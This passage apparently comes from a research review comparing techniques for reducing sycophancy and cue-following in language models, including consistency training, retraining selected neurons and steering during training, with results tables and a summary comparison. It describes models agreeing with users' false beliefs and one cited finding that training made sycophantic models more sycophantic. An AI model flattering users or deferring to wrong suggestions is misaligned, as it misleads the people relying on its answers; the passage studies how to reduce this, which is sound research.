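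There is even less reason to expect BCT to erase the cue, because it constrains only the answer. In Gemma 3 4B, Irpan and colleagues found that BCT moved the activations for the two kinds of prompt further apart, even as the answers became more alike. They did not report training a probe to detect the cue after either method.

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) looked for the cue in another way. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT and two newer methods. One matches attention patterns, and the other uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested option about as often with the cue as without it. They then examined a small group of attention heads that carry cues to the answer.

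On questions where a cue still misled the retrained models, resetting these heads to their values for the plain prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. The retrained models were therefore still using the original route from cue to answer on these questions. The result is weaker evidence about the questions that training had fixed. On those, the Gemma heads that read the cue attended to it about a fifth less after ACT, so they were still reading it.

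Gupta and colleagues also briefly retrained the models on harmless instructions, much like the recovery tests for unlearning. The Gemma models lost 19% to 45% of their improvement. But the same retraining made the original Gemma follow cues more, and after allowing for that, the remaining loss was no larger than the variation between training runs.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, show that training can have a localised effect without a localised loss. Copying one middle-layer activation from a Gemma 3 4B model trained on internal consistency into the original model recovered 78% of the accuracy gain on prompts where training had corrected the answer. The training left MMLU and MT-Bench scores almost unchanged, but none of the methods tested worked on one established sycophancy benchmark.

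### The cost when the user is right

Consistency training treats every cue as extraneous, although a user's suggestion may be correct. Gupta and colleagues tested this on questions that the models got wrong on their own. Before training, the models followed both correct and incorrect suggestions more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less often, and the two drops differed by at most 7 percentage points.

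The training data explain much of this. Four in five suggestions were wrong, and even when a suggestion was right, the training target was the model's own plain answer. For Gemma, that answer contradicted the suggestion in 144 of the 239 cases where the suggestion was correct, so those examples trained the model to reject a correct suggestion.

This drawback may be partly unavoidable, because the correct and incorrect suggestions used the same wording and a model that doesn't know the answer has little basis for telling them apart. How much the drawback matters depends on how often real users are right when the model is wrong, which the experiment doesn't measure.

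Gupta and colleagues tried to make BCT more selective by using targets that depend on whether the suggestion is right. This mostly weakened the training's effect on both good and bad suggestions. They point to the approach in *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) as more promising. It uses reinforcement learning with suggestions that are right half the time, and rewards only correct answers. Models trained this way still did well when the suggestion was right.

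The effect of training also depended heavily on where the cue appeared. Every training cue came before the question. On cues of similar strength, ACT in Llama removed 82% of the harmful influence when the cue came before the answer options but only 17% when it came after them. Training BCT with cues in several positions made it work on cues at the end of the prompt too, but in Llama this halved the benefit for cues at the beginning. An engineer who trained and tested with cues in only one position could easily overestimate how well the training works.

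Consistency training can also worsen a model's behaviour if the model already behaves badly on the plain prompt. Gupta and colleagues cite *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), which found that the training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic, and that ACT increased sycophancy significantly.

### Retraining a few neurons

Retraining can also be localised. In *A Few Bad Neurons* (January 2026), O'Brien, Seto and colleagues retrained only about 3% of the neurons in the MLP layers of two Gemma 2 models. They trained a probe on SAE entries to recognise sycophantic replies, used its weights to choose the neurons, and froze everything else. The models learned to give neutral replies to prompts containing a false belief.

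They compared this with Wei and colleagues' synthetic data and with *pinpoint tuning*, which retrains a few dozen attention heads. The table shows how often each model preferred the answer that agreed with the user on survey questions about three subjects:

| Method | 2B: language research | 2B: politics | 2B: philosophy | 9B: language research | 9B: politics | 9B: philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
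| No retraining | 91.3% | 50.2% | 90.4% | 98.6% | 74.2% | 98.7% |
| Synthetic data | 49.3% | 49.1% | 79.7% | 98.6% | 74.6% | 98.7% |
| Pinpoint tuning | 89.8% | 50.1% | 90.4% | 98.7% | 74.0% | 99.3% |
| Neurons chosen with an SAE | 50.0% | 79.6% | 50.2% | 83.4% | 86.1% | 60.8% |
| Neurons chosen without an SAE | 50.3% | 86.4% | 54.0% | 79.9% | 92.2% | 69.6% |

Retraining the selected neurons greatly reduced agreement on two subjects but increased it on politics. O'Brien and colleagues describe the political result as a fall, although their figures show an increase. The scores near 50% are also ambiguous, because a model that always picks the same letter would score about 50% if the options are balanced.

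The last two rows raise doubts about whether the location mattered. The two probes had very different weights, yet retraining the neurons selected with each gave similar results. O'Brien and colleagues did not try a random 3% of neurons, so perhaps any small set would have done as well. They also reported no general benchmark such as MMLU, so any harm to other abilities is unknown.

### Steering during training

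*Persona Vectors* (2025) uses steering to stop a model from picking up a trait such as sycophancy during fine-tuning. The method adds the trait's direction to the activations while the model trains.

Adding the unwanted trait during training can keep the model from learning it. Suppose the new training data contain a lot of flattery, and the model would have to move 3 units along the flattery direction to imitate them. If the engineer supplies those 3 units, the model can fit the data without changing its weights in that direction. When the engineer stops adding them after training, the flattery goes away. Steering after training would instead have to subtract 3 units from a model that had already learned to flatter.

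According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this prevents the model from learning unwanted personality changes. That makes it useful to a developer about to train on questionable data, but it doesn't remove sycophancy the model already has.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) compares steering during training with steering afterwards, but the two conditions use different models. The first fine-tunes a model on data that show the trait, while the second subtracts the vector from the original model, which was not trained on those data. The study measures resistance to harmful requests and MMLU scores only for steering during training. Its results can therefore show side effects of steering during training, but not whether steering afterwards has fewer.

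### The methods side by side

| Method | What the engineer must know in advance | What it changes | Was decodability tested afterwards? | Main failure or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Which words carry the cue | Prompt | No | Some cues are part of the request |
| Instruction to ignore the cue | What kind of cue to expect | Prompt | No | Decisions can move further from the blind ones |
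| Showing the model its blind answer | Which words carry the cue | Prompt, with an extra run | No | Models sometimes override the blind answer |
| Projection and linear erasure | Labelled examples and a location | Activations | Yes for BERT and embeddings, but not for hiring or films | The feature returns from other tokens or survives in nonlinear form |
| Steering | A direction, a location and a strength | Activations | Rarely; one test found gender easier to detect | Correct agreement can fall too |
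| Deleting SAE entries | Which entries carry the feature | Activations | Only indirectly, by retraining a classifier | Split or absorbed features survive |
| Synthetic data | Claims whose truth the model knows | Weights | No | Flan-PaLM 8B agreed with every false sum |
| BCT | Matching prompts with and without the cue | Weights | No, but activations moved further apart | Correct suggestions lose influence too |
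| ACT | Matching prompts with and without the cue | Weights | No, but heads still carried the cue | Little effect on cues after the answer options |
| Retraining selected neurons | Labelled replies and a probe | About 3% of MLP neurons | No | Agreement on politics rose |
| Steering during training | A direction for the trait and a layer | Activations during training, and so the learned weights | No | Does not remove a trait the model already has |
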